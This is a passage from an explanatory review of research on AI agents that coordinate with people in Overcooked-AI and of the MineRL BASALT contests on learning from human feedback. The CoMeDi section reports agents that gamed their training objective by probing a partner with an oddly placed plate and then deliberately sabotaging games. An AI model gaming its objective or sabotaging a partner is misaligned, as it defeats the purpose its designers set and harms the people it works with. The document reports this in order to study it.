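In most layouts, an agent trained with a competent clone from the start never learned to cook and left the clone to earn the reward alone. The researchers fixed this by starting with self-play and gradually replacing the agent's copy with the clone, except in Forced Coordination, where an agent that does nothing earns nothing. All three kinds of agent also received small extra rewards for useful steps such as putting an onion in a pot, and these rewards shrank to zero during training.

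### What happened in simulation

Each agent played 400-timestep games with the proxy human, and the researchers averaged the rewards over 100 games. They ran the training five times, each time with a different seed for its random choices.

The self-play and population-trained agents scored extremely well with their usual partners, but their scores fell sharply with the proxy human. The clone-trained agent did clearly better with the proxy human than either of these agents, which struggled to match even the clone, a model trained only by imitation.

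Some of the drop was unavoidable, because the proxy human plays worse than a self-play agent and would lower any partner's score. To find out how much, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the proxy human and called its score the gold standard. This score was lower than the self-play agent's score with itself, which shows the effect of a weaker partner. But the self-play agent scored well below the gold standard with the same proxy human, so much of its drop came from being badly prepared for that partner. The clone-trained agent came closer to the gold standard but didn't reach it, since the clone and the proxy human behave differently.

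The researchers also tested agents that searched for a plan instead of learning one. Planning took so much computation that they could test it in only two layouts. They ran games of 100 timesteps and multiplied the scores by four. One planner worked out a nearly optimal joint plan for both players, took the first step, observed its partner's move, and planned again. When paired with itself, it scored even higher than the self-play agent did with itself. Its score fell sharply with the proxy human, apparently because its plans assumed that its partner would move as efficiently as possible.

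Giving a planner the exact proxy human as its model raised the score substantially. With the clone as its model, the planner did very badly, and the pair often spent the rest of the game repeating the same moves. This happened partly because the researchers had made every player deterministic to limit the computation needed for planning, so neither player would ever do something different and break the loop. Still, the planning experiment supports using human models only when the model is exactly right, which it never would be for a real person.

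### Sixty people

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk for the user study. Each participant played all five layouts with only one kind of agent. The clone-trained agent scored higher than both other agents in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. In some layouts, a person and the clone-trained agent scored significantly higher than two people playing together.

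An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, found that agent type affected reward, F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01. In follow-up comparisons, reward was higher with the clone-trained agent than with the self-play agent (p = .01) or the population-trained agent (p < .01).

These figures leave out 41 games. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many others, participants seemed uninterested in making soup and mostly watched the agent or got in its way. The researchers suspected that they were testing the agent's limits because they knew it was an AI. With all games included, the overall result was F(2,250) = 4.10, and the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = .06). The paper reports p < .01 for the overall result, but that F value corresponds to a p of about .018.

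Excluding these games is defensible, because reward is a poor measure of coordination when one player isn't trying to earn any. But the researchers decided to exclude them after inspecting the data, and people who deliberately provoke an agent are among those it would meet in real use. I therefore treat the original comparison with self-play as suggestive.

In a larger study, *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021), 114 people played with several kinds of agent. A clone-trained agent again delivered more soups than a self-play agent (p < .001), which makes that advantage more convincing. The clone-trained agent did not deliver significantly more than an agent from a population of 32, so its advantage over population training looks less secure.

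Carroll and colleagues thought the quality of the clones explained some of the differences between layouts. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit the clones were poor, so the agents trained with them had adapted to behaviour unlike that of real people. Carroll and colleagues also checked how well each model predicted participants' actions. The self-play and population-trained agents had trained with partners like themselves, so they were in effect using themselves as human models. They predicted people's actions badly, while the clone and the proxy human predicted them reasonably well.

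The smaller advantage with real people is harder to interpret because the two experiments used slightly different agents. The researchers improved their training settings after the user study and updated the simulation results, but did not repeat the user study.

### One pot, one direction

After watching the games, the researchers speculated about what went wrong. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot, while people used both. The agent would wait for a person to deliver a soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one. The clone-trained agent used either pot, depending on the situation. In Strouse and colleagues' later study, though, the clone-trained agent also strongly preferred one pot, so training with a clone doesn't seem to produce this flexibility reliably.

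In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-trained agents usually played as though traffic would go in one direction for any given part of the job. When a person came the other way, they collided, and the agent kept trying to move forward until the person gave up. The clone-trained agent was more flexible. It kept to the shorter route when carrying a plate to collect soup, but when carrying onions it tended to adapt to the route the person had chosen.

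In Cramped Room, the self-play and population-trained agents would deliver soup by only one route, even when a person was standing in the way and another route was open. Participants often worked around this by learning to keep clear. The proxy human could not learn to do so, which may be why these agents did worse in simulation than with real people.

That makes team reward a slightly misleading measure of how good an assistant is. A team can score well because the agent adapts to the person or because the person has learned to work around the agent, and you can't tell which from the total. A related weakness of the clone-trained agent was that it had no chance to learn that people adapt to their partners, because the clone never did.

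### Would any unpredictable partner have done?

Carroll and colleagues raised another explanation for their results. The clone behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, so an agent that trains with it encounters a wider variety of situations. That variety, rather than the clone's resemblance to a person, may have made the agent more robust.

"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" argues that unfamiliar situations alone probably don't explain why the self-play agent did badly with the proxy human. Population-based training is supposed to make agents more robust, but the population-trained agent had the same problems. The joint planner also did badly with the proxy human, even though a planner can compute what to do from any position, so unfamiliar situations shouldn't affect it.

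The population result is weak evidence, because three agents with the same network design that train together can easily end up playing alike. The planning result is stronger evidence, because it shows that an agent can fail purely because it expects the wrong behaviour from its partner. But it doesn't show that an imperfect human model is more useful than random variety, since the planner that used the clone did badly too. The paper lacks a more direct test, in which an agent trains with a partner as random as the clone but not based on human play.

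Robustness can also achieve only so much without knowledge of people. If two people have to say the same word, "heads" or "tails", without conferring, they have a good chance of both saying "heads", because each can guess what the other is likely to do. An agent prepared equally for every possible partner has no reason to prefer either word. How much this matters in Overcooked depends on how often the players face such a choice, as they do when two cooks meet in a narrow loop.

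Carroll and colleagues accepted that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance. They had trained a separate agent for each layout, and wanted to try training one agent for all kitchens, which might force self-play to produce more general habits of cooperation. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues later ran a similar experiment (*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, 2025), and their self-play agent scored higher with real people than population-trained agents did. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) attributed most of the failures between independently trained agents to unfamiliar situations. The original agents do seem to have had this weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) noted that a few irrelevant dishes left on the counters could make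 them fail.

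## Did later work solve Overcooked, and was it a good test of coordination?

Later agents cooperated with people in Overcooked-AI much better than the 2019 agents did, and several needed no recordings of human play. In one kitchen, people scored higher with an AI partner than with an expert human. But the original kitchens were a fairly weak test of coordination. Many failures that looked like clashes between partners happened because an agent had reached a position that had not come up in training. Agents that do well in the familiar kitchens also mostly fail in new ones.

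### Partners with different habits and skills

Carroll and colleagues had left open whether an agent needs a human-like training partner or only an unpredictable one. Strouse and colleagues tried to get the benefit of variety without any human data. They wanted an agent that could cope with people's different habits, such as passing on the left or on the right, and with their different levels of skill. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

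1. The researchers train 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point. These agents never meet, so they can settle on different habits. The researchers save copies of each agent during training, called checkpoints, and keep three: one from before it has learned anything, one from when it earns half its final score, and the finished agent.
2. They train a new agent with partners picked at random from these 96. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them. It also has a memory of the game so far, which lets it respond to how a particular partner plays.

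Adding less skilled partners to the training pool more than doubled the number of soups the new agent's team delivered with a proxy human. The team averaged 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the pool contained only 32 finished agents. A pool of 12 partners, made up of three checkpoints from each of four self-play agents, still gave 8.4. Beginners probably help because they leave things in odd places, and the agent has to learn to work around this.

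In the study with 114 people, each participant played 20 one-minute games with different agents and said after every two games which partner they preferred. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with the self-play, population-trained or clone-trained agents (p < .001 for each). The agent also divided its cooking almost equally between two pots, as people did. Participants' preference for it over the clone-trained agent was much less clear (p = .047).

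This is good evidence that an agent can become a good partner without human data. It is weaker evidence that variety is better than imitation, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen for their clones to copy, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues used.

### The player who wanted tomatoes

All the partners in a Fictitious Co-Play pool train to earn as many points as possible, but people don't always play that way. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, by Chao Yu, Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues, describes a failure this caused in a kitchen called Distant Tomato. The tomatoes there are far away, so every partner in the pool learned to cook only onion soup. The final agent never practised with anyone who was making tomato soup, so when a partner made some, the agent added onions and made the soup worthless.

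Yu and colleagues fixed this by giving some of the training partners hidden preferences. A partner's hidden reward is a weighted sum of events in the game:

R_w = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₘφₘ

Each φ records whether an event has just happened, such as someone picking up an onion, and each w sets how much the partner likes or dislikes it. A positive weight on tomatoes and a negative one on onions would produce a player who cooks only with tomatoes. The researchers drew many random sets of weights and, for each set, trained a biased player to maximise the hidden reward alongside a teammate that maximised the game's own score. They kept the biased players whose behaviour differed most, added an equal number of ordinary ones to make a pool of 36, and trained the final agent with this pool.

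Tests with human models would not have shown most of the benefit. When paired with the clones that Carroll and colleagues had released, the new agent was clearly better than the other methods in only one of three kitchens. But with a scripted player that only put tomatoes in pots, it scored 278 points in Distant Tomato, compared with 16 to 23 for the three other methods.

Yu and colleagues then recruited 60 volunteers and divided them among five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, and the new agent ranked highest. When they later played for points, it was the only agent that added a tomato to a partly filled tomato pot, which it did 1.41 times on average. It still put the wrong ingredient in such a pot 0.21 times on average, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the others. With roughly 12 people per kitchen, these differences are only suggestive.

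The hidden weights look a lot like θ in an assistance game, but the final agent is still trained to maximise the game's score, not its partner's reward. It helps with tomato soup only because tomato soup also earns points. It would help a player who wanted to arrange the plates neatly only by accident.

### Looking for habits that clash

Random starting points don't guarantee different habits. Two agents might take different routes to the same pot and still work together perfectly well. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore looked for conventions, or shared ways of dividing the work, that were incompatible with one another. Their algorithm, CoMeDi, trains a series of conventions. Each new convention π_n maximises

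J(π_n, π_n) − αJ(π_n, π*) + βJ_M(π_n, π*)

J is the average score of a pair. The first term rewards the convention for working well with itself, and the second penalises it for working well with π*, the most compatible of the earlier conventions. The coefficients α and β weight the later terms.

Without the last term, the agents found a way to cheat. An agent could put a plate down in a strange place at the start of a game and watch whether its partner picked it up. If the partner didn't, the agent knew it was playing with an older convention and could sabotage the game. The two conventions then looked incompatible even if they divided the work in the same way. J_M removes this option. It is the score from games that start with a random mix of moves from both kinds of pairing and then switch without warning to ordinary self-play, so an agent that sabotages such a game loses points after the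 switch.

Sarkar and colleagues trained one agent on all eight of the resulting conventions and tested it with 25 people in Coordination Ring, the narrow loop. It scored 3.68 on average, compared with 2.08 for a self-play agent and 2.48 for a version without the mixed games. It also narrowly beat an expert human partner, who averaged 3.25 (p = .045). The comparison did not include a Fictitious Co-Play agent.

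They also estimated which convention each person followed most often. For 20 of the 25, this was the convention that ordinary self-play had found. The self-play agent still scored lowest, so learning the wrong convention probably doesn't explain most of its poor performance. No participant followed a single convention perfectly, and the self-play agent had never practised recovering when its partner departed from the convention.

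### What the average score hides

If agents fail mainly in unusual situations, an average over ordinary games is a poor way to find the failures. Knott and colleagues borrowed a method from software engineering, where programmers write unit tests that each check one case. They set up kitchen situations in which the right action would be obvious to a person, and grouped them by what the agent has to cope with:

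- **An unusual state:** somebody has left a finished soup on the counter, and the agent should deliver it.
- **An unusual partner:** the partner insists on delivering a soup while the agent is in the way, and the agent should move.
- **A partner the agent can recognise only from memory:** the partner has stopped playing, and the agent should take over their jobs.

The researchers ran each test 50 times, in several versions that differed slightly in where the players and objects started. None of the agents they trained with deep reinforcement learning passed more than 65 percent of the tests. The tests weren't unreasonably hard, since a hand-designed planner passed 86 percent of the first group, 95 percent of the second and 75 percent of the third.

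Knott and colleagues started some agents' training games from positions taken from recordings of human play. These agents passed more tests, but their average reward with a set of simulated partners stayed the same or fell. A researcher choosing agents by average reward would have had no reason to adopt the change.

Agents that practised with a mixture of clones and planners earned a higher average reward than agents that practised with clones alone, but did about equally well on the tests. The partners used to measure average reward were also a mixture of clones and planners, so the higher reward may only reflect practice with similar partners.

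Knott and colleagues had first tried to measure robustness by having people play with the agents, but people varied so much that a clear result would have needed a very large sample. So it is still unclear how closely the test scores track an agent's usefulness to a real partner. The tests also left out situations with more than one sensible action, such as when either cook could fetch the next onion, although coordination often matters most in these situations.

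### Unfamiliar positions or incompatible habits?

Gessler and colleagues asked how much of the difficulty in Overcooked came from coordination. They illustrated the problem with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob sees the bulb and has to name the animal. He can always get it right by checking whether the number is odd or even, whichever button Alice presses, so they don't need to agree on anything. Agents trained in pairs still failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random succeeded with every partner.

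To see whether the same thing happened in the kitchens, the researchers trained ten agents separately by self-play, then another ten that began their practice games from a wider range of positions. They collected these positions by pairing the agents for trial games and saving every tenth state, but each agent still learned only by playing with itself. The table gives average scores when agents play with a copy of themselves and when they play with one of the other nine (cross-play).

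| Kitchen | Ordinary training: with itself | Ordinary training: with others | Wider starts: with itself | Wider starts: with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the first two kitchens, separately trained agents already worked together almost perfectly. In Forced Coordination, the wider range of starting positions removed nearly all of the loss. Gessler and colleagues concluded that the failures came mostly from unfamiliar positions and that Overcooked is not a suitable test of zero-shot coordination.

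That conclusion is a little too strong, because gaps of 71 points in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit remained. In both kitchens the players move around a loop and have to agree on a direction, so these gaps may come at least partly from incompatible habits. The experiment also paired agents only with others trained by the same method. Two such agents may find Cramped Room easy to share, but the self-play agents of 2019 still struggled with people there.

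### Recipes that only one cook can see

Players in the original game also have nothing to tell each other, since both can see the whole kitchen and know the recipe. In OvercookedV2, a new version by Gessler and colleagues, players see only the squares near them, and only one of them can read the recipe, which the game picks at random. The other player has to find out what to make, and how they can do so depends on the type of kitchen. In one type, the informed player can press a button that shows the recipe to the other player, but loses points for doing so. In another, the players learn whether a soup was right only after delivering it, and can use that feedback to work out a code between them. In the last type, the informed player has to demonstrate the recipe, for instance by putting the first ingredient in the pot.

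They compared training with ordinary self-play, wider starts, Fictitious Co-Play and other-play. Other-play swaps the ingredients around during training so that partners can't rely on an arbitrary code such as "an onion on the counter means the first recipe". Each cell below gives the average score with the usual partner, then with a separately trained one, in the simpler kitchen of each type. Scores can fall below zero because wrong deliveries lose points.

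| How the cook can learn the recipe | Self-play | Wider starts | Other-play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A button reveals it | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Feedback after delivery | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Demonstration | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |

Training from a wider range of starting states, which had almost closed the gap in Forced Coordination, helped much less here except in the demonstration kitchen. Self-play agents had developed private signals, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter, that a new partner couldn't interpret. Fictitious Co-Play's score dropped less with new partners in the kitchen with the button, but partly because it was already so low. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small population for Fictitious Co-Play, and a larger one might do better.

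The demonstration kitchens bring back the hidden goal that Overcooked left out, similar to the one in the cooking game of Malik and colleagues. A person would probably take an onion in the pot as a hint about the recipe. But Gessler and colleagues tested only pairs of agents, so we can't tell from these scores how well an agent would interpret a person's hints, or whether people would think to give them.

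### A kitchen the agent has never seen

Most of these agents played in the same kitchens they had trained in. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024), in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, trained agents on large numbers of computer-generated kitchens and tested them on the five originals, which the agents had never seen. The best method used a second network that learned to design the training kitchens. Its agents earned 13 points on average when paired with copies of themselves, less than the 20 points for a single soup. They delivered at least two soups in about 15 percent of games. Agents with the same kind of network earned 217 points after training on the five test kitchens, so one network could manage all five if it had trained on them.

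The generated kitchens were part of the problem. About a quarter of the random ones were impossible to cook in, and many others required long, inefficient routes. But the agents also failed to carry over what they had learned between very similar kitchens. In another set of 32 layouts, which included rotated and mirrored versions of the same simple kitchen, scores varied widely even where the best strategy was the same.

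Ruhdorfer and colleagues then paired their best agent with unfamiliar partners in the original kitchens, where it often did only slightly better than an agent moving at random. This result alone is weak evidence about coordination, because the agent could hardly make soup even with a copy of itself and so was bound to do poorly with other partners.

In 2025, Jha and colleagues trained agents in many kitchens, which made them work better with real people than population training did. Ruhdorfer and colleagues say those kitchens were variations on the five originals. They also retrained these agents, which then averaged 0.46 points on the 32 new layouts. They call this analysis preliminary, but it suggests that the agents' success with people depended on the kitchens being familiar.

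### Language models as cooks

A language model has general knowledge of kitchens, so it might avoid some of these failures. But Gessler and colleagues point out that language-model agents may have no need to communicate in the original Overcooked. *Collab-Overcooked* (2025) gives them a reason to communicate by dividing up the equipment. In one of its examples, two language-model cooks, Alice and Bob, have to make a pumpkin and chickpea stew. Alice has the ingredients and the chopping board, and Bob has the pot. Alice plans to put the pumpkin on the counter uncut. Bob works out that it has to be sliced before he can cook it, asks Alice to use the chopping board, and waits.

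This is a sensible request, and it depends on understanding both the recipe and what the other cook can reach. But the description Bob receives lists Alice's planned actions, whereas an agent in the original game had to infer its partner's plan from a few steps towards the plates. Bob and Alice also choose whole actions, such as picking up the pumpkin, so the example doesn't involve the step-by-step movements that made narrow kitchens difficult. It tests whether a model can divide up a job and ask for help, which is useful but different from adapting to a silent partner. A single successful exchange also can't establish how reliably a model does this.

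### Did the players need each other?

Teams score by serving soup, but only one of the five original kitchens, Forced Coordination, requires two cooks to make and serve it. In the other four, a quick agent can score well beside a person while hardly working with them.

Yu and colleagues came closest to measuring this dependence directly. In Counter Circuit, they counted how often the person and the agent passed an onion across the counter. Their agent used the counter more than the others did, and its teams also scored higher, which suggests that the extra points came at least partly from working together. The count covers only one action in one kitchen. Sarkar and colleagues offered a more general comparison, the average score of a person cooking alone. A team that barely beats this score is getting little from its second cook.

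People also notice things that the score doesn't measure. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, the clone-trained and population-trained agents had similar scores, but participants preferred the clone-trained one (p = .003). One participant complained about partners that got "stuck" until the participant moved out of their way.

A high score with unfamiliar people is good evidence that an agent can cook in that kitchen and cope with the ordinary mistakes people make there. It is better evidence of coordination in the Forced Coordination layout, or in a kitchen where the agent has to learn the recipe from its partner. Even a perfect score in the original game would not be evidence that the agent could work out what a person wanted.

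## How did MineRL BASALT test tasks that have no reward function?

MineRL BASALT used human judges because its Minecraft tasks have no simple measure of success like the number of soups served in Overcooked. The judges' choices separated good agents from bad ones, but this took thousands of comparisons. The contests were less successful at promoting the training methods the organisers favoured. Both years' winners relied heavily on hand-written code, and the agents that learned from people's preferences in 2022 did no better than one that only copied human players.

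### Four tasks and what a program would miss

The instructions for the 2022 contest, which *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* reproduces, were roughly as follows:

- **FindCave:** The agent starts on a plain and has three minutes to get inside a cave. It may not dig down from the surface to reach one.
- **MakeWaterfall:** The agent starts in steep hills with a bucket of water. It has five minutes to build "a beautiful waterfall" and take a scenic picture of it. Minecraft has no camera, so the picture is whatever the agent sees when it ends the game.
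- **CreateVillageAnimalPen:** The agent starts in a village with fences and animal food. It has five minutes to build a pen next to a house and get at least two animals of the same kind into it, without harming the village.
- **BuildVillageHouse:** The agent has 12 minutes to build a house in the style of the village, again without harming it, and then turn around slowly to show the result.

A program could check whether the agent had emptied its bucket, and perhaps whether the water was in view at the end, but not whether the waterfall was beautiful.

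"Don't harm the village" is hard to turn into a programmed rule, even though the instructions give examples of harm, such as attacking villagers, damaging houses or farms, and taking animals from existing pens. A program that penalised only these actions would allow an agent to build its pen across the village's main path. One that penalised every change to the landscape would punish an agent for levelling the ground, which the instructions permit. Style is just as hard to define, because the organisers preferred houses that differed slightly from their neighbours.

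Finding a cave is less vague, and a program with access to the game's internal data could probably check it. The organisers barred participants from extracting such data, even during training, because real-world systems usually have no perfect simulator.

Shah and colleagues expected AI systems to face similar problems outside games. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to buy a diamond necklace, without realising she would then be unable to pay her rent. A good assistant would point this out before buying it. Nobody can list in advance every instruction an assistant should question, but an AI assistant could learn from people when a human assistant would question one.

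Shah and colleagues made a similar argument about regulation. Legislators can't easily define "fair" or "safe" precisely enough for a program to check, but they could require developers to train a system to match what a reasonable person means by the word. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that this wouldn't settle whose judgement to use when reasonable people disagree.

They also thought the games researchers normally used revealed too much about the goal. In many Atari games a wrong move kills the player, so an agent that only seeks out new situations tends to score well without ever seeing the score. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an agent that received the same reward at every step reached about a third of an expert's score, because a robot that stays upright keeps earning points. A method for learning from people could therefore look successful in these games while learning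 very little from people. Minecraft players pursue all kinds of goals, so an agent can't tell from the world alone that it should build a pen.

### Which video is better?

After the deadline, the organisers recorded each agent in worlds set aside for testing. A judge read the task description, watched two agents attempt the same task in the same world, and chose the better one or called a draw. The organisers turned these choices into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for ranking players in games. TrueSkill estimates each player's skill and how uncertain that estimate is, so a result changes a new player's rating more than that of a player with a long record.

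The organisers rated agents separately on each task and then put the ratings on a common scale. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, give the formula for converting a rating x into a score:

score = (x − μ)/max(σ, 1)

Here μ is the mean rating on the task, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of the ratings' spread. An agent's final result is its average score over the four tasks. Dividing by σ prevents a task with widely spread ratings from deciding the contest.

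The minimum of 1 is for tasks where all the agents perform alike. Suppose four agents build equally poor houses and get ratings of 24.9, 25, 25 and 25.1. The standard deviation is about 0.07, so without the minimum the last agent would score 1.4 instead of 0.1 for a difference that is probably noise.

The rules allowed almost any method. To check for cheating, the organisers retrained the leading agents from the teams' own code, using at most four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback across all four tasks. Training code could display questions on screen, and the organisers offered to hire people to answer them.

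Shah and colleagues had foreseen that human judges might disagree with one another, give weight to unimportant details, or leave participants unsure why an agent had scored badly. The organisers were not very worried about judges' biases in a contest, since participants were supposed to aim for whatever the judges preferred, but noted that these biases would matter in real use. An assistance game scores the assistant by what its own user wants, whereas BASALT scores an agent by how a stranger interprets the instructions and a video.

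### Three winners and no live feedback

The first contest, in 2021, received 271 submissions, and ten teams entered agents for all four tasks. Participants could start from recordings of people doing the tasks and an agent the organisers had trained on those recordings by behaviour cloning. That agent learned to walk up to waterfalls but usually did not make its own. The organisers thought this was because pouring water is a tiny fraction of what people do in the recordings.

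These are the scores of the three winning teams and the cloned agent:

| Team | Average | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 0.67 | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| obsidian | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Cloned agent | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 |

KAIROS won because of its score on the waterfall task, and its average over the other three tasks was slightly below zero. The organisers thought a second round of judging could plausibly have reordered the top three. No team made much progress on the house-building task, where scores ranged only from −0.12 to 0.18.

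The three teams used quite different methods. KAIROS trained a network on about 82,000 hand-labelled images to recognise things such as caves, animals and mountains. The network's output fed into a hand-designed state machine, a set of stages with rules for moving between them, which determined what the agent did next. The agent learned to walk around by imitating people, but much of its other behaviour was scripted. For example, a script ended the game once the network assigned a high probability to the agent being in a cave.

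Obsidian used IQ-Learn, a form of inverse reinforcement learning that learns from demonstrations how valuable each action is. Its agent also had a memory of earlier moments in the game, which helped it stay near a waterfall it had just made and end the game there. Similar agents without a memory would wander off.

The team NotYourRL trained a reward model from preference comparisons, but ran short of time and had a program supply the preferences. The program always ranked a clip of a person above a clip of the agent, and a clip of the agent above one of random play. It also ranked clips from later in a game above earlier ones. The reward model's predictions matched these rankings more than 80 percent of the time on all four tasks, but training with it did not visibly improve the agent's behaviour. The team submitted an agent trained only by imitation.

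This shows that a reward model can predict preferences accurately without being useful for training. A network can often tell a person's play from an agent's by how smoothly the camera moves, without learning anything about animal pens. The result is weak evidence against using human preferences, because none were collected. Shah and colleagues thought real human feedback would probably have helped.

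None of the top teams used live human feedback, in which people respond to an agent's behaviour while it trains. This made retraining much simpler for the organisers, but it also meant the contest barely tested the kind of learning that the ten hours were meant for.

Participation was lower than the organisers had hoped. They reported about 300 registered participants, although they listed 358 individuals for the same contest in their 2022 paper. MineRL Diamond, a sister contest in which agents earned reward for progress towards mining a diamond, had about 450 participants and 1,190 submissions. Only about five BASALT teams did something other than modify or extend the cloned agent.

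The organisers suggested several reasons for this. Participants found the submission system difficult to use, and even the cave task was too hard for them to try out ideas quickly. Without a reward function, they also struggled to tell whether a change had improved their agent. The public leaderboard was supposed to help, but it had so few human judgements that its ranking was completely different from the final one. The organisers could fix the submission system, but they couldn't add a reward function, because the benchmark was designed to test tasks without one.

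### Starting from an agent that could already play

For the second contest, the organisers gave participants a new starting point, OpenAI's VPT (Video PreTraining), a large network that had learned to play Minecraft by imitating people. They explained in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Fine-tuning from Human Feedback* that large pretrained models had become impressively capable, and that the problem now was directing those capabilities towards useful tasks. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, put VPT's training data at about 70,000 hours of web video and 2,000 hours of recordings that included the players' keystrokes and mouse movements.

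The controls also became more realistic. An agent now had to open the inventory screen to craft an item, as a person does (AIcrowd, *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022*, 2022). But agents built on VPT could already walk and explore, so they differed mainly in how well they placed blocks and whether their actions formed a coherent plan.

The contest received 504 submissions from 63 teams. The organisers attributed the increase partly to a new introductory task, making a diamond shovel, which did have a reward function. For the main tasks, they replaced their small pool of contractors with 65 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers had to pass a quiz about Minecraft and justify each choice in writing, and the organisers discarded 417 poor answers, leaving 3,049. Judges called a draw in 28 to 44 percent of comparisons, depending on the task, down from 80 percent in 2021. Agents may have become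 easier to tell apart, or the new judges may have been more willing to pick a winner.

The organisers also had two expert players, a random agent and a VPT model fine-tuned by behaviour cloning do the same tasks:

| Player | Average | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| First human | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
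| GoUp (winner) | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| voggite | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Cloned VPT | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.38 | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 |
| Random | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

The text of the organisers' paper gives GoUp a total of 2.09, but GoUp's four scores in the leaderboard add up to 2.91. With either total, GoUp won easily but was still much closer to the cloned agent than to either human.

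GoUp noticed that in all four tasks the agent walks around, finds a suitable target and then does something there. It used a fine-tuned VPT model for the walking and trained separate networks to recognise caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. Scripts handled most of the rest. To build a house, for example, the agent ran fixed action sequences for the pillars, walls and door. A state machine switched control between these parts.

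UniTeam, which placed second, used VPT to search the demonstrations for the moment most like the agent's current situation. The agent copied what the person did next until the two situations diverged or 128 timesteps had passed, then searched again. UniTeam's agent was better than GoUp's at finding caves but little better than the cloned agent at making waterfalls.

Voggite improved the cloned agent by giving more weight to rare but important actions. The team also programmed certain actions to trigger a change in behaviour, so that after pouring its water the agent would start climbing down the mountain to take the picture. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), a thesis with a chapter on the contest, suggests why this was useful. The fine-tuned VPT model could see only a short stretch of recent play, so it had trouble carrying out long plans. Once the waterfall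 had been out of view for long enough, the model had no record of making it.

KAIROS and KABasalt tried to use preferences as the organisers had intended. KAIROS replaced its 2021 system with an agent that learned from the demonstrations and a reward model based on human preferences. KABasalt also planned to combine imitation with a reward model, but its main achievement was getting VPT to work with existing reinforcement learning software.

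Both teams' agents scored slightly below the cloned agent on average, although each built better houses. The differences are too small to show that learning from preferences made the agents worse, but there is no sign that it helped.

The conditions also made these methods difficult to use. When the organisers retrained an agent, it had four days on a single 2014 Tesla K80 graphics card to learn all four tasks. The contest's judges took about five minutes per comparison. At that rate, ten hours of feedback would yield roughly 120 comparisons, or 30 per task. A team could get more by using short clips and asking fewer questions, but judging behaviour from video still takes time, which is relevant to the later move to text.

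The organisers had hoped that counting all four tasks would encourage general methods over task-specific code, but in both years the winning agent relied on a lot of task-specific code. The rules allowed this. The organisers had kept them loose because people building AI systems in the real world face no limits on their methods. But a script for building a Minecraft house is of little use for anything else, and it works only because a programmer already knows what the house should look like. The organisers tried to reward ambition separately through research prizes, which their advisers gave to UniTeam, KABasalt and KAIROS.

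### A dataset of human judgements

In 2023 the organisers released the contest data as *BEDD*, so that researchers could keep using the tasks without running a contest. It contains 361 hours of people doing the four tasks, in 13,928 videos, with the keys and mouse movements for each frame. The 2022 contest paper had described the demonstrations as more than 600 hours. *BEDD* also contains all 3,049 comparisons from 2022, which cover 17 agents and human players and cost nearly $15,000 to collect. Researchers can have judges compare a new agent with recordings of the old ones.

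The judges chose a winner from each pair of videos and also answered several specific questions, which revealed differences that a single success rate would hide. GoUp's agent made waterfalls almost as often as the human players, but judges thought its locations and photographs were much worse. For the village tasks, one question was which player had done less harm. The dataset's creators expect a random agent to do well on this question and badly on the others, because an agent that achieves nothing usually does no damage. The harm answers are therefore informative only alongside a measure of whether the agent did the task.

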